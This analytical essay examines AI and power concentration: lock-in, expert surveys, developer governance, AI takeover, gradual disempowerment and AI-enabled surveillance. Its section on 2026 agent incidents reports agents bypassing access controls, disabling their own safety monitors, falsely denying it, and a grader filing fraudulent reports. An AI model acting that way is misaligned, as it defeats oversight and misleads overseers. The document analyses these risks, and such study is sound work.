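The regime's values would also have to remain stable. This would be easy if engineers could keep an AI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, so that learning new facts never altered them. Human values, however, are spread across habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, and experience changes them. If AGI resembles people in this respect, its values could drift over a century of governing. The regime might respond by storing the original AGI and restarting from it whenever the working copy drifted. But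 each restart would erase what the working copy had learned, which would be a serious handicap against a competent opponent.

So the regime would need to have no outside rival, and this is the premise I'd expect most sceptics to attack.

80,000 Hours concedes that a coup in one country does not amount to control of the world, because no single institution today makes all the world's important decisions. But Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever seized its government could go on to control everyone else.

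The objection to this scenario is that AI capabilities spread quickly and several developers compete. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. 80,000 Hours accepts that self-improvement might stall and let laggards catch up, and that more companies could reach the frontier if progress comes to depend less on expensive training and more on computing power for running models.

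Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when AI speeds up its progress tenfold. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. If the second company then speeds up just as much, it stays three months behind. The lead is now far more valuable but still only three months long, so the leader has to use that time to stop its rivals for good. It might manage this against a smaller company by buying up chips or sabotaging a training run, but stopping a state with nuclear weapons would be much harder. A leader whose pace kept increasing would have better odds, because the gap in capability would keep widening.

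The concentration of hardware supports both sides. A rival can copy an idea much faster than it can build a chip factory. But the companies that make the chips and own the data centres mostly don't train the leading models, and they could refuse to supply a developer that looked dangerous.

Competition makes a single world ruler less likely, but ten companies or governments could still each disempower the people who depend on them. Hadshar describes a milder outcome of this kind, in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds power and elections hardly matter.

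Even people sympathetic to the idea have found the case for permanence thin. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own series of essays, which had suggested that societies might stay stable for billions of years. It calls the treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and cites only some informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller study. That study makes a good case that AGI could remove several of the usual causes of political change. That a particular regime would last forever is a much stronger claim, because it requires all three premises to hold at once, and the third looks doubtful while several states and companies are close to the frontier. A regime that outlives its founder by decades is easier to believe in. It would not meet the strict definition, but the people living under it would still be unlikely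 to get help from any court.

### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest-rated risks, which all scored 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 11% with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

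When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, ranked higher.

The 18% covers outcomes much less severe than a permanent dictatorship, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of one. The survey described power centralisation as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality, which is much closer to Amnesty's meaning than to Stead and Hobbs's. The bar for catastrophe was also fairly low. Authoritarian lock-in would count, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The experts who rated severity had expertise in the risk concerned, but nobody has a track record of predicting events like these. The study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends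 well beyond a few dozen specialists, but it provides little evidence about how many experts expect that power to become permanent.

### What restrains a developer now

A chief executive who wanted to follow Forethought's script today would have to get past the company's own owners and directors. Anthropic has one of the more elaborate arrangements, and its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public sets out the details. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares that carry most of the control:

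- One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats, one of them vacant. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its power has no expiry date. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank.
- The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it.

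Neither share entitles its holder to any profits. Anthropic completed the offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The filing warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

This does restrain a single ambitious founder. If a majority of the seven cannot agree on how to vote, their vote splits in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust can also choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive.

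But the trust's power is limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

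The structure protects Anthropic's mission from investors who want faster profits. It protects less against permanent rule by a small group, because seven founders acting together are the kind of group Stead and Hobbs have in mind. Directors also can't act on a secret loyalty they don't know about, and such a loyalty is meant to stay hidden from them. Human employees are more likely to notice one, but the chief executive in Forethought's story replaces them first.

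AI models might refuse to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 576 requests for help in shifting power, in settings that ranged from workplaces to governments. A third came from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, a third from users who wanted someone else to lose power, and a third from users who wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. The researchers added 192 requests that had nothing to do with power but that models often decline. They sent all the requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, and another AI model judged whether each answer gave any significant help.

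On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to disempower someone and 23.6% of requests to take someone's power. The order was the same for every model. The models refused more often when more people stood to lose power, rejecting 13.8% of attempts to take it from an individual and 41.3% of attempts to take it from a whole society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. When a request set the United States and its allies against China and its allies, the models were slightly more willing to help disempower the American side, but the refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

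So the models seem to recognise a power grab, yet they gave some help with more than half of the requests aimed at a whole society. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the requests never specified any means. A model could respond with advice on lawful campaigning, and partial help didn't count as a refusal. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

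A larger limitation is that PowerBench tests what ordinary users can get from a model. The leaders of a frontier developer could train a version that never refuses and keep it for themselves. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to have internal security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a model without its safeguards.

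## Power held by AI systems themselves

Securing a model against a dishonest chief executive helps only if the model does what its legitimate users tell it. People who think about catastrophic risk also worry about two outcomes that could happen without anyone plotting to take power. In an AI takeover, systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend seize control. In gradual disempowerment, every system may do as instructed, but companies, governments and other institutions no longer need people and so stop serving them.

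### How a takeover could happen

The argument's first premise is that developers are trying to build systems that outperform people and can pursue a goal for a long time without help. Its second is that training will give some of these systems the wrong goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument in order to criticise it, gives two reasons to expect this: nobody has a reliable way to give a system human goals, and it is easy to find goals that are useful at first and disastrous later. For example, a system built only to maximise a company's revenue might make money for a while, then pursue revenue in openly harmful ways once it had enough influence.

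A wrong goal could lead an AI system to seek power. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well might seek them whatever its final aim. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats takeover as a rational choice, which makes sense for the system only if it has a realistic chance of success. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list the conditions for such a chance: capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards.

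None of this requires a system to be conscious or to hate anyone. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power, and the claim about goals is open to dispute. Models learn from human writing, and developers put a lot of effort into rewarding honest and helpful behaviour, so the resulting goals might be close enough to the intended ones. Nobody can safely test this by giving a system enough power that people can't switch it off, and good behaviour in a system they can switch off is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't.

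### Where the likeness to a coup ends

Davidson's comparison between an AI takeover and a human coup holds up well when applied to Forethought's story of a secretly loyal AI. If the hidden goal had got into the first model through a training mistake, with no chief executive involved, the rest of the story could unfold as before. Davidson concludes that many of the precautions also overlap. An audit for hidden loyalties might also find hidden goals, and monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour guards against both dangers. In practice the two events could be hard to tell apart, because a plotter who replaces human supporters with AI has nobody left to check whether the AI is loyal to them.

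A coup leader chooses the coup's goals, and history gives a fair idea of what such people want, whereas nobody would have chosen the goals behind an AI takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson still leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse. People willing to seize power are likely to be worse than average, and some are sadistic or vengeful, while developers train current models to be patient and kind. But Davidson also notes that an AI takeover would itself show that much of the training had failed, and that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness. The conclusion is rightly tentative because it depends heavily on how present-day models behave.

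Deterrence also works differently, because most people who consider a coup are afraid of prison or death, and an AI system may have no equivalent fear. Good monitoring and well-defended networks could still discourage a system that weighs its chances, by making failure likely. They would do less to discourage a system that misjudges its chances, or one that gains control gradually while carrying out an ordinary task.

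A failed takeover by an AI system, unlike a failed coup, leaves no conspirators for a court to try. The developer may have been careless but never wanted the outcome, and no court can sensibly punish the system.

### Losing influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to take it. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also influence them without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

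If AI takes over the work, much of that influence disappears:

- **In the economy**, workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. Without wages they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.
- **In the state**, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live off oil.
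- **In culture**, even a harmful ideology has always needed enough living followers to keep it going. An ideology that AI systems create and spread would not.

These institutions may not keep one another in check. A government could, for example, tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would support people economically but reduce their influence over the government, because they would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against such policies. And any company or country that kept people in charge would risk losing to a rival that didn't.

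The process could end with people still rich but with little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In a harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Early signs might be misleading, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that even AI aligned with particular people or groups could take civilisation towards outcomes nobody wants. He compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows how a group can lose power without anyone seizing it, but the aristocrats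 lost theirs to other people, who could later be taxed, outvoted or overthrown.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a milder form of disempowerment that already occurs in real conversations with AI models, and distinguishes it from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two are linked, because people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams reflect human values less well but do the work more cheaply, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want, even while people are still nominally doing it.

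Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. Their feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would instead interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrived. This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that opposition gets harder as people lose the economic and political weight that made strikes and protests effective, so the outcome depends heavily on whether people resist early.

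The claim that institutions serve people fairly well is also open to doubt. Someone who has spent years on a watchlist could reasonably doubt that the state has served them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some mechanisms now tie institutions to human wishes, and say they are not judging whether those institutions are just. But if those mechanisms already fail many people, AI may weaken them sooner, and for the same people first.

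Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and of any realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this definition if people can still take them back. Kulveit and colleagues explain why taking them back would get harder, but they don't show that it would become impossible.

### Rights without a wrongdoer

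Under the human-rights test that decided Glukhin's case, a public authority that interferes with a right must justify the interference. An AI system that seized power would be neither a state nor a legal person, so it would have no legal duty to justify its actions, and no court could require it to.

Lawyers could try to make the AI system, or an entity closely tied to it, legally responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that an AI agent act through an "A-corp", a corporation with assets and a human owner. This could help when an agent damages someone's property. The paper also considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment, and concedes that some kinds of disempowerment will need political safeguards.

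Rights law obliges states to protect people as well as to leave them alone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change, a harm with no single culprit. By the same reasoning, a government that let a developer build a plainly uncontrollable system could be violating its citizens' rights before any takeover happened. Judges would have to decide how much evidence of a future catastrophe is enough to support such a claim.

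Gradual disempowerment is harder to describe in these terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it and no defining event. For example, a company replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry uses AI to draft regulations, and a voter asks a chatbot for advice. Each step may be lawful and even sensible, so a court examining each one separately might find no violation. Everyone would still have the right to vote, but voting would have less influence on how the country is run.

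A rights framework can therefore cover some of the injuries, such as losing a home or a fair hearing, and a state's failure to prevent them. It is much less suited to describing a loss of collective influence that leaves every individual right formally intact.

### The sceptics

Some critics of the AI industry think that talk of rogue machines is itself harmful. They argue that it makes a company seem uninvolved in what its own product does, and that lawmakers worry about future machines while companies escape responsibility for the people their products already hurt.

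Several parts of this argument appear in the critics' own texts. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of existing or near-term technologies, and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. If that is right, blaming "AI" is imprecise, and attention should return to particular products and the companies that sell them. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, argue that the vision of autonomous systems outperforming people tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. *AI risks* (2023) observes that business revenue drives some participants in the debate and national security drives others, and warns that lawmakers who miss these motives may miss the real consequences of their choices.

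The critique is right about responsibility, since a company decides how to train a system and what to connect it to. But a warning can be true even if a company benefits from it, and worrying about misaligned AI does not have to excuse the developer. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames OpenAI for training its GPT-4o model on users' thumbs-up ratings, which made the model flatter people so much that the company had to withdraw an update. This alignment failure was also a present harm. Ignoring the longer-term debate has drawbacks too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has handed that debate to the right by refusing to engage seriously.

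In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep control of. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations changed how they worked. They also doubt that test scores show how useful a model is in real work. Their main policy recommendation is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

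If they are right about test scores, a takeover is further off than one would infer from those scores, because seizing and holding a country is much messier than any test. Their argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, as Jedlička expects, but Kulveit and colleagues fear what those institutions will choose under competitive pressure, however slowly they adopt AI.

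### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began publishing cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations about such activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

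In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Doubts about whether this was ethical had appeared more than once in its written reasoning. In October, two agents disabled or weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour, and one falsely denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

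These disclosures cannot show how common the behaviour is. The reporting scheme is voluntary, and researchers and journalists revealed some earlier incidents before OpenAI did (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

The incidents do strengthen parts of the takeover argument. Agents used unapproved methods to pursue tasks, sometimes concealed this, and went unnoticed for months. On 27 occasions during one training run, a model wrote notes telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, thinks training probably rewarded successful cheating, because an automated grader rewards cheating it fails to detect. That counts against Davidson's hope that developers will reward mostly good behaviour.

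These cases show no sign of an agent gaining power that people could not take back. OpenAI took one misaligned internal model offline, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, and paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest, and entrenchment is several steps beyond a stolen dataset. For now, the incidents fit the digital-rights threat model rather well, because an identifiable company built the agents and identifiable organisations suffered the intrusions.

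They are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every agent obeyed. OpenAI's use of AI models to grade other AI models is more relevant. In October, one of these graders tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. The company had handed part of its oversight to the kind of system it was trying to oversee, though it could still reverse that decision. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure such dependence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised.

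## Whether AI removes the manpower limits on repression

Both camps' fears depend on the claim that AI could do the work for which repression now needs many people. Governments need people to watch cameras, keep files, make arrests, guard prisons and disperse crowds at gunpoint. This limits repression in two ways. These people cost money, so a government can watch and coerce only as many people as it can afford to. They can also refuse, by ignoring an order, leaking a document or joining the crowd. If AI can do their work, both limits weaken.

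Repression is limited by its cost and by the risk that people will refuse orders, and these limits need not weaken at the same time. Software that analyzes video and text makes surveillance cheaper even if every soldier is still human. To remove the risk of refusal, a ruler needs machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials and will obey. Digital-rights groups write mostly about cost, while people who worry about coups write mostly about refusal.

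### The cost of watching

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that the greatest protections of privacy used to be practical, because following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that an FBI agent on foot cost about $50 an hour and a covert team of five cost $250 an hour. Tracking a phone cost as little as four cents an hour, according to Gizmodo's *It’s Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*. At those rates, 28 days of continuous surveillance would cost $168,000 with the team and about $27 with the phone.

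Bankston and Soltani wanted judges to consider how much a new tracking method lowers the cost of surveillance. By their rule of thumb, a method that costs a tenth as much as the one before it violates people's expectation of privacy, and so the Fourth Amendment. But their figures covered only the collection of location data, and in 2014 police still had to pay someone to interpret it.

The ACLU's work on AI is largely about that remaining cost. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), its analyst Jay Stanley argued that video had become cheap to collect but was still expensive to watch. The United States had about 40 million surveillance cameras by one industry estimate, and nobody watched most of the footage. Even paid monitors were not much use, since Justice Department experts had found that most people's attention falls below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching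 screens. Stanley wrote that no agency would hire "armies of expensive and distractible humans" to watch everything, but that software could do it.

The software of 2019 recognised only the objects and actions that developers had laboriously trained it to find. Newer models combine vision with language, so a user can type a request in ordinary words, such as an alert for anyone "behaving suspiciously". Stanley's update, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), put the price of analysis at roughly ten cents per hour of video. Watching one camera around the clock would therefore cost about $876 a year, and watching all 40 million would cost about $35 billion. A government could instead watch the most useful 1% for about $350 million. Stanley also warned that the models were unreliable. An industry analyst who tested one product found some results very impressive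 and others very bad.

The same labour saving applies to written records and location data. In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told the court that AI can digest in moments what would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. The brief, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), also describes a Customs and Border Protection program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search.

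*AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026) concludes that the government "is no longer limited by the number of people it employs". This is true of much of the surveillance but overstates the case for the actions that follow, since the border program still needs an agent to stop the car.

People who carry out surveillance can refuse too, which the argument about cost tends to leave out. Some of the ACLU and CDT's evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked in 2013. The documents showed that the agency was collecting nearly five billion mobile phone location records a day. An agency that replaces its analysts with software saves their salaries and has fewer people who might leak documents as Snowden did.

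### The possibility of refusal

Forethought's report on coups argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history. According to the report, soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter therefore has to win over many people, most of whom expect the plot to fail.

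A robot army would not depend on thousands of separate decisions to obey, as a human army does. If every robot ran the same model, the model's developers would largely have determined in advance whether the robots would obey, and an order that worked on one robot would probably work on all of them.

Forethought doesn't expect anyone to build an unquestioningly loyal army openly. In one of its scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief, and there is little time to argue. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order.

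In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest. Mass resignations would normally make it harder for a president to govern, but here the AI can fill the vacancies.

After a coup, the new ruler could replace strikers, and even the supporters who helped with the coup, in the same way. This is how the manpower argument leads to fears of entrenchment.

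Removing the manpower limits on repression would take far more than cheap video analysis, because robots would also have to do physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even at that price, robots could replace a ruler's soldiers only if they were able to do a soldier's job.

A ruler would also need some people for a long time, including those who make the chips, repair the robots and keep the power on. They could refuse to work or sabotage the machines. But there would be far fewer of them than today's soldiers and police, so the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. The machines might also refuse illegal orders if their developers had trained them to.

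### Why rulers needed citizens

If rulers shared power because they needed people, they might stop sharing it when the need disappears. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why elites gave other people the vote and found several reasons that involve this kind of need.

War gave rulers one reason to share power. Leaders could raise mass armies more easily if they also extended political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and citizens asked for the vote in return. Industry gave rulers another reason, because factory owners increasingly depended on educated workers, who gained bargaining power as a result.

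Automated weapons would reduce the need for conscripts, and automated work would reduce the need for a large educated workforce. Von Knebel thinks taxes might still give citizens some protection, since governments would have to pay for their wars. Elites might keep the population content with public services, as the Gulf states do. Von Knebel suspects such autocracies could be the most stable, because people would support them.

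Von Knebel is sceptical of another popular theory, that rulers gave way because they feared an armed population, and finds little correlation between widespread gun ownership and democracy. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, and the rebels still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Yet the review also cites work that explains democratisation in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as an attempt by elites to prevent unrest. These findings are consistent if the crowd's weapons endanger a ruler less than soldiers who won't fire on the crowd. In that case, replacing the soldiers matters much more than disarming the public.

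Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is young, that the samples are small and that many other factors could explain the patterns. The timing of suffrage laws around wars does not prove that governments passed them to get soldiers. Even if they did, a country may keep its elections long after the original reason has gone, because courts, parties and habits have grown up around them. History gives a reason to worry about automation, but no earlier state has stopped needing its people's labour altogether.

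### Evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) has the best data on whether AI helps a government control its population. The researchers collected 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts, from a database built on news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies.

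Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy more of this AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because places with more unrest might have bought more AI anyway, the researchers also used the weather to estimate the effect. When protests are breaking out around the country, thunder or rain can affect whether people in a given city join in, and there is little reason to think that it otherwise affects police contracts. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

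The effect of the purchases was harder to measure, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings more unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half.

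Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest, which fits Stanley's argument that footage matters little until someone or something watches it. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought had no such effect either.

The study also found that police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who could analyse its output. Language models can now do part of that desk work.

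These results have several weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a city owns isn't random, and a city that buys more may also be stricter in ways the data miss. Beraja and colleagues tested some alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' hopes of promotion, and none explained the result. The estimate that AI weakens the effect of the weather is also fairly imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, although it is more significant once they account for population. News reports may also miss some unrest because of censorship. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

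The study is good evidence that facial recognition lets a government control more people with fewer police. It can't show whether AI overcomes officers' refusal to carry out repression, because human officers acted on the facial recognition results.

### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI will disappoint dictators. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alert. A regime that sets the threshold low will accuse many innocent people and anger them, while one that sets it high will miss real opponents. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that better AI can't remove it.

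Their main reason is the familiar problem that searching everyone for something rare produces mostly false alarms. In their example, a 99% accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

The regime could have agents check every alert, but then it would have to pay for people again. If each file took eight hours at Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, clearing the list would take about 31 agents a full year and cost $4 million. A country of 100 million people would need about 3,100 agents. A large police state could certainly find that many, so the false alarms make mass screening more expensive but far from impossible.

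Anastasopoulos and Lian give other reasons for doubt. People who know what the system looks for will use coded language or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's behaviour soon goes out of date. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

The main example is China's pandemic health codes. Software gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine someone to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Public anger about the controls grew, and in November protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped many of its restrictions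 in December, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

China's COVID health codes show that automated control can provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. They are weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because they were designed to track a disease and people were also angry about the lockdowns. The Communist Party stayed in power despite the unrest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying someone the state already suspects. Moscow police needed only that ability to find Glukhin, and Chinese police were mostly buying the same ability. The objection applies to a more ambitious system that would search a whole population for future opponents, so it does little to undermine the results of Beraja and colleagues.

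### What cheap review could change

The calibration dilemma is most severe when a regime has one automated test and a limited number of people to check the results. But if AI can also do the checking, the regime can examine each flagged person again. The table continues the example of a million people and ten threats, using invented accuracy figures for illustration. It assumes that every check is 99% accurate and that errors in one check are independent of errors in the others.

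| Independent checks | Innocents still flagged | Real threats still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 10,000 | 9.9 out of 10 |
| Two | About 100 | 9.8 out of 10 |
| Three | About 1 | 9.7 out of 10 |

Under these assumptions, two more rounds of review eliminate almost all the false alarms while losing very few real threats. No officer has to open a file until the third round is over.

The checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. A journalist who often phones dissidents will look suspicious to any system with access to the call records. Different models may also have been trained on much the same text, or on the same prejudiced police files. If each extra check cleared only half of the remaining innocent people, 2,500 would still be on the list after three checks. If the later checks repeated the first one's mistakes exactly, all 10,000 would remain.

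A regime could make the errors more independent by using different kinds of evidence, such as location data for one check and private messages for the next. This gives it another reason to collect as much data as possible. But it would still struggle to know how accurate the checks were, because nobody can tell which of the people it arrested would have done something.

The calibration dilemma constrains governments that still need their citizens, but it would be much less of a constraint on the kind of ruler Forethought describes. A regime suffers for its false alarms because the people it wrongly accuses have colleagues who can strike and relatives in the police. If machines did the work and the policing, the regime could withstand the anger of many more people.

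It also does little to help the 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat them mainly as a problem for the regime, whereas a digital-rights group sees them as the people who need protection.

### Iran in January 2026

Anastasopoulos and Lian's account of Iran is a hard test of whether force still depends on people. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, and the cameras did not stop them. By this account, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

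Even with the cameras, the government still needed thousands of men who were willing to shoot when deterrence failed, and it brought some of them from abroad. Its reasons are not clear from this account, but foreigners have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd, so a ruler who doubted the local forces would have a good reason to use them. If that was the motive, the possibility that local forces would refuse to shoot was still affecting what the regime did.

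Iran's rulers still depended on people to carry out the repression, but this did not save the protesters because enough people obeyed. Refusal is a useful check when many soldiers share the crowd's loyalties, but a weak one when a ruler has a committed minority or can bring in outsiders. Obedient machines would give every ruler the willing force that Iran's rulers had to find among loyalists and foreign allies. Iran is therefore evidence that AI had not replaced human force by early 2026, and also a reason not to rely too heavily on human conscience.

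### What each camp concludes

Digital-rights groups want the law to limit surveillance, as high costs once did. Stanley asks lawmakers to prohibit the use of video analytics for mass surveillance and to limit its other uses. Gorski and Toomey want Congress to close the data broker loophole by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The ACLU of Massachusetts supports a state ban on selling precise location data and local rules that let residents and their representatives decide on surveillance tools before police use them.

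Such laws work only if officials obey them. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports that Springfield police use video software that relies heavily on facial recognition, although a local ordinance bans city agencies from using face surveillance. A tight budget would have prevented this more reliably than the ordinance did.

Forethought is more concerned with ensuring that a ruler still needs other people's cooperation. It proposes that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It wants these rules in place before AI can help a plotter much, because someone who already commands an obedient army can ignore a new law.

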